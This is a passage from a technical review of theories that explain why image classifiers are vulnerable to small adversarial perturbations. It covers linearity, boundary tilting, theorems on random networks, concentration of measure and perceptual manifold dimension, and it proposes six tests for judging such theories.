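Another experiment by Li and colleagues was better controlled. They found the CIFAR-10 training images that ten small networks all consistently misclassified, and trained a deeper network without them. For comparison, they trained one network on the full set and another with the same number of images removed at random, to check that the smaller training set was not responsible. The network trained without the difficult images was more accurate on adversarial examples and slightly less accurate on ordinary ones. This is evidence that the difficult images contribute to vulnerability. Li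 and colleagues proposed more specifically that networks build fragile "bridges" between distant images of the same class, but they acknowledged that the experiment tested this only indirectly.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, describes a training set meant to exclude patterns that small perturbations can reverse. Networks trained on it in the ordinary way were more robust. Vulnerability could still require both fragile patterns in the data and a training method that exploits them. The researchers therefore went too far when they inferred from this result that vulnerability does not come from a particular type of model or training method.

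It also matters which variable the experimenter changes. Gorton and Lewis think vulnerability comes from superposition, in which a layer stores more properties of the input than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap and interfere. In small artificial models, they changed the amount of superposition, and robustness changed. They also used adversarial training to change robustness, and superposition changed. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they report only the adversarial training experiment. Its result fits their theory, but it would also fit a theory in which adversarial training reduces superposition as a side effect.

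The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) discusses whether a theory deserves extra credit for predicting a result in advance, including a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next will be heads. Another writes down predictions for all 100 tosses before the first one, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person's prediction for the last toss far more, since 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method.

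Some philosophers deny that timing matters in itself. John Maynard Keynes argued that a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has other grounds in its favour, which make it stronger. Fitting a hypothesis to known data can also be sound. If someone draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and estimates the share of black tickets from those draws, the same draws strongly support the estimate.

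Theories of adversarial examples rarely have only one unknown number, as the urn does. A theorist who already knows that perturbations are small, transfer between models and look like static can choose among many assumptions until the theory yields all three properties. A result is therefore a fair test only if the theorist didn't use it to build the theory. An old measurement can meet this condition, but that is hard to verify afterwards. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions before they run the experiment.

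### Six tests

The six tests below combine these demands, though none of the works above proposes them as a set. Each test includes a hypothetical result that would count against a theory. A theory need not cover all six, but its proponents should say which ones it covers before they see the results, because narrowing its scope only after a failure is an ad hoc repair.

1. Size. A theory should predict the length of the smallest perturbation that causes an error, at least to within an order of magnitude. Suppose it predicts an L2 distance of about 1 for a CIFAR-10 network, and an attack finds errors at 0.1 for most images. The theory is then wrong, however good or bad the attack. If the attack finds nothing closer than 3, the evidence against the theory is weaker, because a better attack might find a shorter perturbation.

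2. Direction. Since dozens of independent directions can lead from one image to a nearby error, a theory may have to predict a set of directions and not just one. Experimenters can then alter images along these directions without running an attack. It would count against the theory if the alterations caused no more errors than random noise of the same length.

3. Dependence on dimension, data, architecture and training. Experimenters should vary these one at a time, as far as they can. Suppose a theory implies that the distance to the nearest error, as a fraction of the input's length, shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, whatever the data. Enlarging every picture from 32 by 32 to 64 by 64 pixels, by repeating each pixel four times, quadruples d but adds no information. The fraction should then be half as large for networks trained on the enlarged pictures. If it stayed the same, the theory would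 be wrong.

4. Transfer. A theory should predict which networks a perturbation will fool besides the one it was made for, and which it will not. If transfer comes from patterns that both networks learned from their data, removing those patterns from one network's training data should prevent it. The theory would be in difficulty if perturbations transferred to that network just as often as before.

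5. Response to an intervention. Changing the supposed cause should change robustness by roughly the predicted amount, with accuracy on unaltered images and other likely influences held as constant as possible. For the theory that superposition causes vulnerability, a damaging result would be a pair of equally accurate networks, one with half as much superposition as the other, that fail at the same perturbation size.

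6. Absence. Karl Popper objected to theories so flexible that they could explain any conceivable observation. A theory of vulnerability should therefore identify networks or tasks that do not have it. If a shortage of training data is the cause, vulnerability should disappear once there is enough data. Researchers could test this with artificial pictures, which a computer can generate and label without limit. If they kept adding pictures until more made no difference, and the usual attacks still succeeded, a shortage of data could not be the whole explanation.

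## Are networks vulnerable before they are trained?

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, and its answers mean nothing. If tiny changes to the input already flip those answers, vulnerability may come from how networks are built and how many numbers each input contains, regardless of the training data. Several theorems show that tiny changes flip the answers of most random networks. It is much less clear whether this explains anything about trained networks.

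### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to deep networks being too linear, whereas early speculation had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. They pointed out that engineers prefer components that behave almost linearly because these make networks easier to train. The ReLU (rectified linear unit), for example, passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Sigmoid units flatten out for large inputs, but engineers tune them to stay mostly in their nearly straight middle section. In a nearly linear network, thousands of tiny changes to the input can add up just as they do in a linear score.

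The success of their one-step attack was the main evidence. They also tracked a network's ten class scores as they moved an image of a digit further in the attack direction. The scores followed visibly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of perturbation sizes.

For contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a shallow RBF network, which is strongly nonlinear. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. The low confidence is weak evidence that nonlinearity protects a network, since the RBF network was still wrong more than half the time. They also tried deeper networks with similar units, but every model nonlinear enough to resist the attack fitted its training data badly. They concluded that networks that are easy to train are also easy to perturb.

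### Linear classifiers that resist attack

Tanay and Griffin found this argument unconvincing. In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, they point out that linear classifiers are not vulnerable at all for some classes of images, and that the perturbations that fool a linear classifier of 3s and 7s look very different from those that fool a deep network on photographs.

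A linear classifier can resist adversarial perturbations. Suppose the two classes are plain grey pictures, one with brightness 0.4 and the other with brightness 0.6. A classifier subtracts 0.5 from each of the 3,072 inputs, multiplies the results by 0.01 and adds them up. The lighter pictures score about 3.07, and the worst perturbation at a budget of 8/255 moves the score by only 0.96. With larger pictures, the attacker still has to change each pixel by more than 0.1 to change the predicted class, because the score and the movement both grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

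High dimension therefore makes a linear classifier vulnerable only if the worst-case movement grows faster than the score. According to Tanay and Griffin, vulnerability depends on the angle between the decision boundary and the surface that contains the data. Adversarial examples arise when the boundary tilts until it lies close to that surface, as in Petersen and Zech's example of a nearly horizontal boundary.

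Tanay and Griffin link the tilt to regularisation, which in a linear classifier usually means a penalty on large weights. Vulnerability is lowest when the penalty is very strong, because the classifier then comes close to assigning each input to the class with the nearest average. With a very weak penalty, the classifier overfits the training data by tilting its boundary, and strong adversarial examples appear. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks and conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along directions in which the data vary little.

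Random weights do not depend on the data, so nothing aligns the network's decision boundary with the differences between classes. Random networks are therefore a good way to test how much vulnerability dimension and architecture can cause on their own.

### Why one step flips a random network

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, give the clearest version of the argument. Their network has d inputs, one hidden layer of k units and a single output:

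f(x) = (1/√k) × Σ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ · x), summed over the k units

The activation function ψ could be the ReLU. Each unit has d weights, wᵢ, drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1/d. Each aᵢ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The network classifies x by the sign of f(x). The argument has five steps.

1. Input. If the input numbers are typically about 1 in size, the input's length is about √d, or 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture.
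2. Output. Each product wᵢ · x is then a normal random number of typical size 1. The sum over the units has k terms with random signs, so its typical size is about √k, and the factor 1/√k brings it back to order one. With ReLUs, the typical output is about 0.71.
3. Gradient. The gradient is a similar sum, (1/√k) × Σ aᵢ ψ′(wᵢ · x) wᵢ. Each vector wᵢ has a length of about 1, and the vectors point in nearly unrelated directions. Most of the sum cancels in the same way, and the gradient's length is also of order one, again about 0.71 with ReLUs.
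4. Step. If the gradient stayed constant, a step of length |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖ in the right direction would bring the output to zero, and a slightly longer one would flip its sign. Both quantities are of order one, so the step is too. Compared with the input's length, it is only about 1/√d.
5. Stability. The gradient does change along the way, so the proof has to show that it changes by much less than its own length. For smooth activation functions, Bubeck and colleagues show that a step of length 1 changes the gradient by at most about 1/√d, apart from logarithmic factors.

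ReLUs make the fifth step harder, because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. With 3,072 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, moving the input a distance of 1 in a random direction switches about 57 units. Each switch moves the function to a neighbouring linear piece with almost the same slope, and together the switches change the gradient by about 0.08, roughly a tenth of its length.

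This weakens an experimental objection to the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the line from an image to its adversarial version crosses many linear pieces, and that attack directions tend to cross more pieces than random directions do. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption of linearity. But the slope may change little from one piece to the next, so counting pieces doesn't test whether the network is nearly linear. That test requires comparing the gradient at the image with the gradient at its adversarial version.

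The argument also gives a simple example of a universal perturbation. In the ReLU network, Bubeck and colleagues could replace the gradient with the direction Σ aᵢwᵢ, which does not depend on the input. Moving a typical input in this direction raises the output, and moving it the opposite way lowers it. A single perturbation can therefore flip most answers of one sign, but not those of the other.

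### Wider and deeper networks

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved the first theorem of this kind, for fully connected ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Gradient descent with small steps finds the perturbation. Unlike theorems about every classifier, which depend on the distribution of inputs, this result holds for any distribution, so it covers tasks for which a robust classifier exists. Daniely and Schacham consider these tasks the most interesting, since people do them without being fooled.

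Later theorems removed the condition on width. Bubeck and colleagues allowed a hidden layer far wider than the input, though not exponentially wide. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width, which had left open the possibility that exponentially wide networks are robust even though narrower ones are not. The proof requires the function to be nearly linear only along its gradient, not in every direction around the input.

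Some limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that random ReLU networks can compute an almost constant function if their depth grows as a power of the input dimension. Such a network has no adversarial examples, but only because it gives every input the same answer. Montanari and Wu point out that if a very deep random network gives both answers often enough, adversarial examples must still exist for reasons of geometry. But a single gradient step may not find them, because the function becomes rougher with depth.

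The theorems mostly describe what happens as networks grow, so Bubeck and colleagues also tested random networks of moderate size. In networks with one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and 50 hidden units, a gradient step flipped the answer in all 10,000 trials. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way once they were large enough, and the required size seemed to grow with depth.

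### What the 2026 theorem adds

Image classifiers usually have convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. At each position, a layer stores several numbers, called channels. A colour photograph has three channels, for red, green and blue.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) proved that random convolutional networks, including those with ReLUs, also have adversarial examples, with no limit on width. But the proof gives no method for finding them. It guarantees that every input has an adversarial example within a distance of the input's length divided by roughly the square root of the number of channels, a weak guarantee when there are few channels.

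In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel replaced the number of channels in this bound with the total number of inputs, N (positions times channels). For any fixed input whose entries are at most 1 in absolute value, a single gradient step flips the network's answer with probability at least 95% over the random weights. The step's length is at most a constant that depends on the depth and the activation function. If most entries are not close to zero, the step is about 1/√N of the input's length, which is essentially the smallest order possible for random weights.

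The theorem has these assumptions:

- The network has a fixed number of convolutional layers, followed by one weighted sum. Its convolutions wrap around at the edges of the picture.
- The number of positions is large, and no layer has more channels than there are positions.
- The number of channels does not increase too much from one layer to the next. In every layer, including the input, it is at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions.
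- The activation function is smooth and zero at zero, with bounded first and second derivatives, and its slopes at r and −r are never both close to zero. This excludes the ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the theorem also holds for the ReLU.
- The weights are independent normal random numbers on the usual scale.

Ordinary photographs have too few channels to meet the condition on the input. The proof bounds one failure probability by 2tPe^(−0.005c), where t is the number of convolutional layers, P the number of positions and c the smallest number of channels. For a single layer and 224 by 224 positions, this bound falls below 1% only when c is above about 3,200.

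The constant that bounds the step is also very large. Even with one layer and an activation function whose slope is always 1, the proof guarantees only that the step is shorter than about 14,700, whereas a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a length of at most 388. The theorem therefore shows how the distance scales in very large random networks, but does not predict the distance for any real image classifier.

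### More inputs, larger total gradient

Montanari and Wu show that in a random network with one hidden layer and d inputs, the gradient is close to a list of d independent normal numbers, each about 1/√d in size. Its Euclidean length therefore stays of order one as d grows, but the sum of the absolute derivatives grows in proportion to √d. To first order, that sum determines how much an attacker with a fixed L-infinity budget can change the output.

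For the ReLU network above with 3,072 inputs, this sum is about 31. On a scale where a typical input is 1, changing every input by 0.023 is enough to move the output by 0.71, its typical size. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 inputs, the sum is about 219, and changing every input by 0.0032 is enough.

Trained networks show a similar trend. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank photographs to several sizes and attacked a range of networks, including some designed to be robust. Attacks needed less distortion to reach a given success rate as resolution rose. The researchers leave open whether the trend comes from the architecture or from the geometry of the data. Shrinking a photograph also removes detail, so the experiment changed more than the number of inputs.

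### What survives training?

In trained networks, adversarial examples lie at roughly the distance that the random-weight argument predicts. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones. They scaled each digit to a length of 28, the square root of its 784 pixels, so that the predicted distance was about 1. For most digits, they found an adversarial example within a few units. On CIFAR-10, the predicted distance for a mid-grey picture is 0.5, and the standard network fails on every test image when perturbations can have an L2 norm of up to 0.5. But many other theories also predict small distances, so this agreement is little reason to prefer the random-weight theory.

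The theorems do not apply to trained networks. They assume a fixed input and random weights drawn independently of it, whereas training adjusts the weights to the data. A statement that holds for most possible weights may be false for the few that training produces. For example, most random networks classify photographs no better than guessing, but training reliably produces networks that do better.

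Adversarial training also produces exceptions to the vulnerability. Paiton and colleagues found that it moves the decision boundary farther from the images without changing the architecture or dimension, so architecture and dimension alone are not enough to make a trained network as vulnerable as standard ones are.

The theory also has trouble explaining why adversarial perturbations transfer between networks. The gradients of two independently drawn random networks are nearly perpendicular. With 3,072 inputs, a step along one network's gradient typically changes the second network's output only about a fiftieth as much as an equal step along the second network's own gradient. Perturbations should therefore hardly ever transfer between random networks, but they often transfer between trained image classifiers. The cause must be training or the data. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that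 trained networks all come to resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data.

Some of the initial randomness can still survive training. In a fully connected network, each update to a first-layer unit's weights is a weighted sum of training inputs, so gradient descent never changes the part of those weights perpendicular to every training input. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST digits are black, which is stored as zero, in every training image. The weights attached to these pixels therefore keep their random starting values unless a penalty on large weights shrinks them. An attacker can exploit these weights by brightening the corners. This is a form of boundary tilting, since the leftover weights tilt the boundary along directions in which the data do not vary.

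It is unclear how much of the vulnerability of real image classifiers comes from such leftovers. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights across the whole image, so training changes them in nearly every direction. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks that start from random weights stay nearly linear after training. Training fully connected networks from much smaller first-layer weights could test whether the leftovers matter. If they do, these networks should be more robust than networks started from weights of the usual size, at the same accuracy, especially to perturbations along directions in which the training data do not vary.

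## Does high-dimensional geometry make vulnerability unavoidable?

The random-weight theorems hold for any fixed input and for most random networks. Another group of theorems holds for every classifier if the inputs are spread widely enough over a high-dimensional space. Most of the debate is about whether photographs meet this condition. If they do, no architecture or training method can prevent adversarial examples.

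### Concentration on a sphere

Concentration of measure is the tendency, in many high-dimensional spaces, for almost every point to lie close to any set that is not tiny. Spheres are the clearest example. Half of an ordinary globe's surface lies within 30 degrees of the equator, while on a sphere in 500 dimensions, half lies within 1.7 degrees. This happens because a point's height above the equator is only one of its 500 coordinates. If the sphere has radius 1, the squares of those coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√500, or 0.045.

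A classifier that makes errors on 1% of the sphere resists attack best if those errors lie as far as possible from the other points. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which sets have the smallest surroundings for their size, shows that a round cap at one pole keeps the errors farthest away on average. On the globe, a cap with 1% of the surface ends at a latitude of about 78 degrees. In 500 dimensions it has to extend down to about 6 degrees, because there is so little surface higher up. Even with this arrangement, a typical point, which lies close to the equator, is only about 0.1 from an error.

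Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a formula. If a classifier errs on a share μ of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the value that a standard normal random number exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of 1% this value is 2.33, and 2.33/√500 is 0.104. The formula gives these distances for other cases:

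| Error rate | 100 dimensions | 500 dimensions | 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.233 | 0.104 | 0.042 |
| 0.1% | 0.309 | 0.138 | 0.056 |
| 1 in a million | 0.475 | 0.213 | 0.086 |

For comparison, two random points on such a sphere are about 1.41 apart. Making fewer errors helps, but slowly. To double the distance from 0.104 to 0.208 in 500 dimensions, a classifier has to reduce its error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000.

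### Networks trained on two spheres

Gilmer's group tested the formula on an artificial task, telling points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. But when they used gradient steps to search for errors on the inner sphere, they found one at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on it. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

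The researchers also trained 60 networks of three designs on varying amounts of data. Whenever a network's error rate was high enough to measure, the distance to its nearest error was close to the largest that the formula allows. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually found no errors.

One of the three designs shows how a network can be so accurate and still have errors nearby. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, with one coefficient for each of 500 axes, and it classifies perfectly only if every coefficient lies in a certain range. After training on a million points, most of the coefficients were outside that range, yet the estimated error rate was below one in a billion. A random point has a small component along every axis, so the errors in the coefficients average out. An attacker can prevent this by moving the point along an axis whose coefficient is out of range.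 With unlimited training data, the same design learned to classify perfectly.

The formula does not apply to that perfect solution, because a classifier without errors has no errors nearby. A simple rule also separates the two spheres perfectly by checking whether a point's length is above or below 1.15. On this task, the theorem therefore explains vulnerability as a result of having some errors, but does not explain why networks make any errors at all. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a way to learn a robust classifier for the spheres from data. In high dimensions, the distance between two random points is very close to 1.41 if both are on the inner sphere, about 1.64 if they are on different spheres, and about 1.84 if both are on the outer sphere. Linking every pair of points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above 1.41 joins the inner points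 into one dense cluster and leaves the outer points isolated. A small perturbation barely changes these distances.

### Cubes, generators and other spaces

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the result from spheres to any space in which measure concentrates. Let h(α, ε) be the smallest share of inputs that can lie within ε of a set containing at least a share α of them. Then for every classifier,

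error rate under attack ≥ h(ordinary error rate, ε).

The proof is short. The classifier's errors form a set, an attacker can reach them from any input within ε, and by definition the share of such inputs is at least h. The difficult part is calculating h, which depends entirely on how the inputs are distributed. (Daniely's theorem on random convolutional networks also rests on an isoperimetric inequality, but one for rotations, which he applied to the random weights.)

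Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem that does not require the classifier to make any errors. Their inputs are points in a cube whose coordinates run from 0 to 1, like the brightness values of an image. The theorem concerns any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest density of that class, where 1 means an even spread over the whole cube. With a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, the theorem guarantees that a random member of the class is misclassified, or lies within an L2 distance ε of a point with a different answer, with probability at least

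1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

For U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.3% in any dimension. The cube for CIFAR-10 images has a diagonal of √3,072, or about 55, so a distance of 1 is tiny compared with that.

The guarantee depends heavily on U. If a class is spread evenly over the images whose values all lie between 0 and 0.5, it fills only 2^(−3,072) of the cube. U is then 2^3,072, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26, which is more than the distance between two random points in the cube (about 22.6). Real photographs are much more restricted than this class, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

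The choice of norm also matters. A classifier that checks only whether one input value is above 0.5 divides the cube in half. An attacker can change its answer at any point with an L2 change of at most about 0.5. But with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the attacker succeeds only where that value is within 8/255 of 0.5, which is about 6% of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are weak for the L-infinity norm and that this is not merely a flaw in the proof. Most robustness tests on CIFAR-10 use that norm.

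Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed instead that images come from a generator, a function that turns a list of d independent normal random numbers into a picture. Any classifier divides the space of these lists into regions, one for each class. If no region holds more than half of the probability, more than 80% of the lists are within a distance of 2 of another region, however large d is. If the generator's Lipschitz constant is L, a step of length 2 between lists changes the picture by at most 2L. If L = 1 and pictures are scaled to the same typical length as the lists, about √d, the change is at most 20% of the picture's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000.

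Fawzi and colleagues also derived a result about transfer. If two classifiers disagree on only a small share δ of images, the bound guarantees that the same small perturbation of an image can change both answers, for all but an extra 2δ of images beyond the exceptions in the single-classifier bound. This shows that shared perturbations exist, but not that an attack on one classifier will find them, and it does not explain why transfer fails in some experiments.

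### The theorems also apply to people

Fawzi and colleagues noted that a theorem about every classifier also applies to people. If a smooth generator with many inputs produces natural images, then for any task there must be small perturbations that change people's answers. So if people do resist small perturbations, natural images cannot come from such a generator.

The same reasoning works against Shafahi and colleagues' theorem. The theorem also applies when the classifier is the ground truth, meaning the labels that people would give. If cat photographs had a low enough density, most of them would lie within a tiny distance of an image that people would not call a cat. A network that changed its answer there would be right to do so, so the image would not be an adversarial example as defined earlier. But people still see a cat after a barely visible change to the pixels, although experiments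 with very brief glimpses have found some influence. Cat photographs must therefore be packed too densely for the theorem to guarantee such small distances.

This argument is strong because it doesn't require measuring the distribution of photographs. It leaves open how much robustness could improve at a given perturbation size, and whether a network could learn to achieve that improvement.

### How concentrated are real images?

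Gilmer and colleagues made a first comparison on MNIST, whose handwritten digits, unlike points on a sphere, vary much more in some directions than in others. They cut off the outermost 1% of the digits along the direction of greatest variation and found that the average digit was 6.59 away from this region. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. A classifier could therefore make slightly more errors on these digits but keep them about five times as far away.

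In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues estimated h for real data. Their method searches for a region that contains a required share of the images, with as few other images as possible within the perturbation budget of that region. For the L-infinity norm, they covered dense clusters of images with boxes and took everything outside the boxes as the error region. They fitted the boxes to training images and measured the region on test images.

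On CIFAR-10, they found a region that contained 5.94% of the test images and came within 8/255 of only 18.13%. A classifier that erred exactly there would have a robust accuracy of about 82%. To compare their estimate with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which had an ordinary error rate of 12.70%, they looked for a larger region:

| Data and L-infinity budget | Errors: region / network | Errors under attack: region / network |
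|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.35% / 1.20% | 8.28% / 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 14.22% / 12.70% | 29.21% / 52.96% |

The network for digits was close to the estimated limit, but the one for photographs was far from it. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration is not the only reason for vulnerability. Later networks support this conclusion. The best CIFAR-10 network in the RobustBench tables misclassifies 6.32% of unaltered images and 26.29% under attack, much closer to the region's 5.94% and 18.13% than the earlier network was.

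The gap is even wider for L2 changes. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region whose share of CIFAR-10 images grows only from 5.14% to 5.83% at a budget of 0.49, roughly the budget at which the standard network fails on every image. Their search can miss better regions, so the true limit may be even lower. However, they point out that learning a classifier that errs only in such a region may be much harder than finding the region, or even infeasible.

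Adversarial training gives further evidence that ordinary networks are not at the limit. Networks trained on the two spheres are close to the best possible distance, so they can become more robust only by making fewer errors. But on photographs, adversarial training makes networks far more robust even though they usually make more errors on unaltered images. Zhao therefore calls the sphere theorem a warning about geometry and doubts that it explains practical adversarial examples by itself.

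In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023), Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of input dimensions grows. This condition is not sufficient, because two tiny sets can still touch. If the sets are also far enough apart, a robust classifier exists. The two classes of plain grey pictures described earlier are an extreme case, because each class is a single point.

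### Does adding pixels make networks easier to fool?

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits as in the test of dimension proposed earlier, repeating each pixel to fill a b × b block, which multiplies the dimension by b². They proved that the best achievable robustness relative to the image's L2 length does not change. Their proof uses a classifier that averages each block of a large digit and passes the result to a classifier for the small digits. Averaging reduces the L2 length of any perturbation by a factor of at least b, so an attacker needs a perturbation b times as long, and the image is also b times as long.

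They then trained networks on digits of several sizes. With ordinary training, the networks for larger digits were much easier to fool. With adversarial training, doubling the width of the digits doubled the perturbation needed to fool a network, as the theorem implies for the best classifiers. The ordinary networks were therefore more vulnerable on large digits because of how they learned, not because of a geometric limit.

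The kind of image affected vulnerability more than its dimension did. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 inputs, almost the same number as CIFAR-10 images, and both datasets have ten classes. Yet the CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with and without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the photographs being more varied, which lowers the density U. This is plausible, but they did not measure U, and the photographs may also be harder to classify for other reasons.

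In the resolution experiments mentioned earlier, published in June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used more realistic pictures than enlarged digits. They trained 192 networks, one for each combination of four architectures, four defences (including no defence), four resolutions and three tasks. The tasks were recognising vegetable seeds, recognising dishes of food, and identifying which AI image generator had made a picture. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per input value that was enough to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

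The mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 for the most robust networks on food pictures, and by more than 20 for the most robust ones on generated pictures, as images grew from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. That growth multiplies the number of inputs by 39. If networks failed at a fixed L2 distance, as both the random-weight theorems and Shafahi and colleagues' theorem with a fixed U would suggest, the mean squared change would also fall by a factor of 39. The L2 distance instead rose from about 2.0 to 5.2 for the most robust food networks and fell from about 0.29 to 0.16 for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on the generated pictures, so no rule based on dimension alone fits both cases.

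The researchers also checked whether the theorem's assumptions hold. They calculated the volume of the smallest box that encloses each class and is aligned with the directions in which its images vary. They wrote this volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of inputs, so a larger λ means a smaller box. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. The theorem requires π times the mean squared change to exceed λ, but that product was typically below 0.001. With these values, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is negative and therefore uninformative.

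These volumes are probably too small. To have enough images, the researchers flipped, rotated or filtered each of the 300 seed photographs in a class to make about 100 altered copies, but 300 originals cannot show everything that varies among such photographs. Even so, λ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the theorem to apply. Higher resolution did increase vulnerability in these experiments, but the concentration theorem cannot explain why.

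### The images that a network accepts

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Alessandro Salvatore, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli look for the cause of vulnerability in the network rather than in the distribution of images. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images, natural or not, that the network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. They propose that standard networks are vulnerable because this set has so many dimensions that every image is close to some image in it.

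To sample the set, they ran the search from pure noise described earlier, following the gradient from values drawn evenly between 0 and 1. They then measured how the resulting images vary. Their main measure, the participation ratio, is

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where the λⱼ are the variances along the principal directions, the perpendicular directions that together account for all the variation. If the variance is the same in k directions and zero in the others, the ratio is k. For a standard CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. For the natural images in a class it was about 10, and another method, based on the distances between neighbouring images, gave about 20.

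A simplified model connects dimension with distance. Salvatore and colleagues replace the accepted set by an ellipsoid of dimension d, centred on a random point in the cube of D-dimensional images. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then about

(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each coordinate of a random point has variance 1/12, so the difference between two random points has variance 1/6 per coordinate. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no width, the image has to cover the whole difference, which gives the first term. In the other d directions it only has to reach the ellipsoid's surface, which gives the second.

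For a ten-dimensional ellipsoid in the space of CIFAR-10 images, the first term is about 510. In simulations with radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell to about 50 once the ellipsoid had all 3,072 dimensions. (The formula gives only about 11 for these radii, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.)

Salvatore and colleagues tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. They expected more robust networks to have perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, and the participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, reaching about 250 for the most robust networks. They also expected lower-dimensional manifolds to lie farther from random images, and the squared distance rose from near zero to about 600. Distances from real photographs were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern.

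Salvatore and colleagues repeated the measurement on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, counting an image as accepted if its similarity to a caption was at least 0.6. For captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", the participation ratio was above 135,000, out of 150,528. A control caption, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", gave about the same result. They take this as further evidence that CLIP's concepts are badly misaligned with human ones. But since random letters give a similar dimension, the measurement may reflect how easily CLIP responds to altered noise more than its concept of a bedroom. Ordinary photographs typically score only about 0.3 against a vague caption, so the threshold of 0.6 probably also excludes most real pictures of bedrooms.

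### Does high dimension cause fragility or result from it?

The samples start from noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. A million images of pure noise would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because the sample is finite. A slight change to a noise image is enough to make a fragile network confident, so the samples remain almost as varied as the noise they came from. We would therefore expect the figure of 3,060 if fragility came first.

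A robust network requires much larger changes. The gradient then has to add patterns that the network associates with the class, such as outlines, and the samples become more alike. Their participation ratio falls, and their distance from the starting noise grows. Both predictions would therefore come true even if high dimension did not cause vulnerability. The distance from noise to a confident answer is nearly a measure of robustness, so its correlation with robust accuracy is expected.

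Starting the search from photographs of other classes instead of noise would help to separate the two explanations. On a standard network, tiny perturbations should make the network confidently classify most of these photographs as cats. The samples would still look and vary like ordinary photographs, so their participation ratio would probably be much closer to 10 than to 3,060. If so, the measured dimension of the same perceptual manifold would depend heavily on where the search started.

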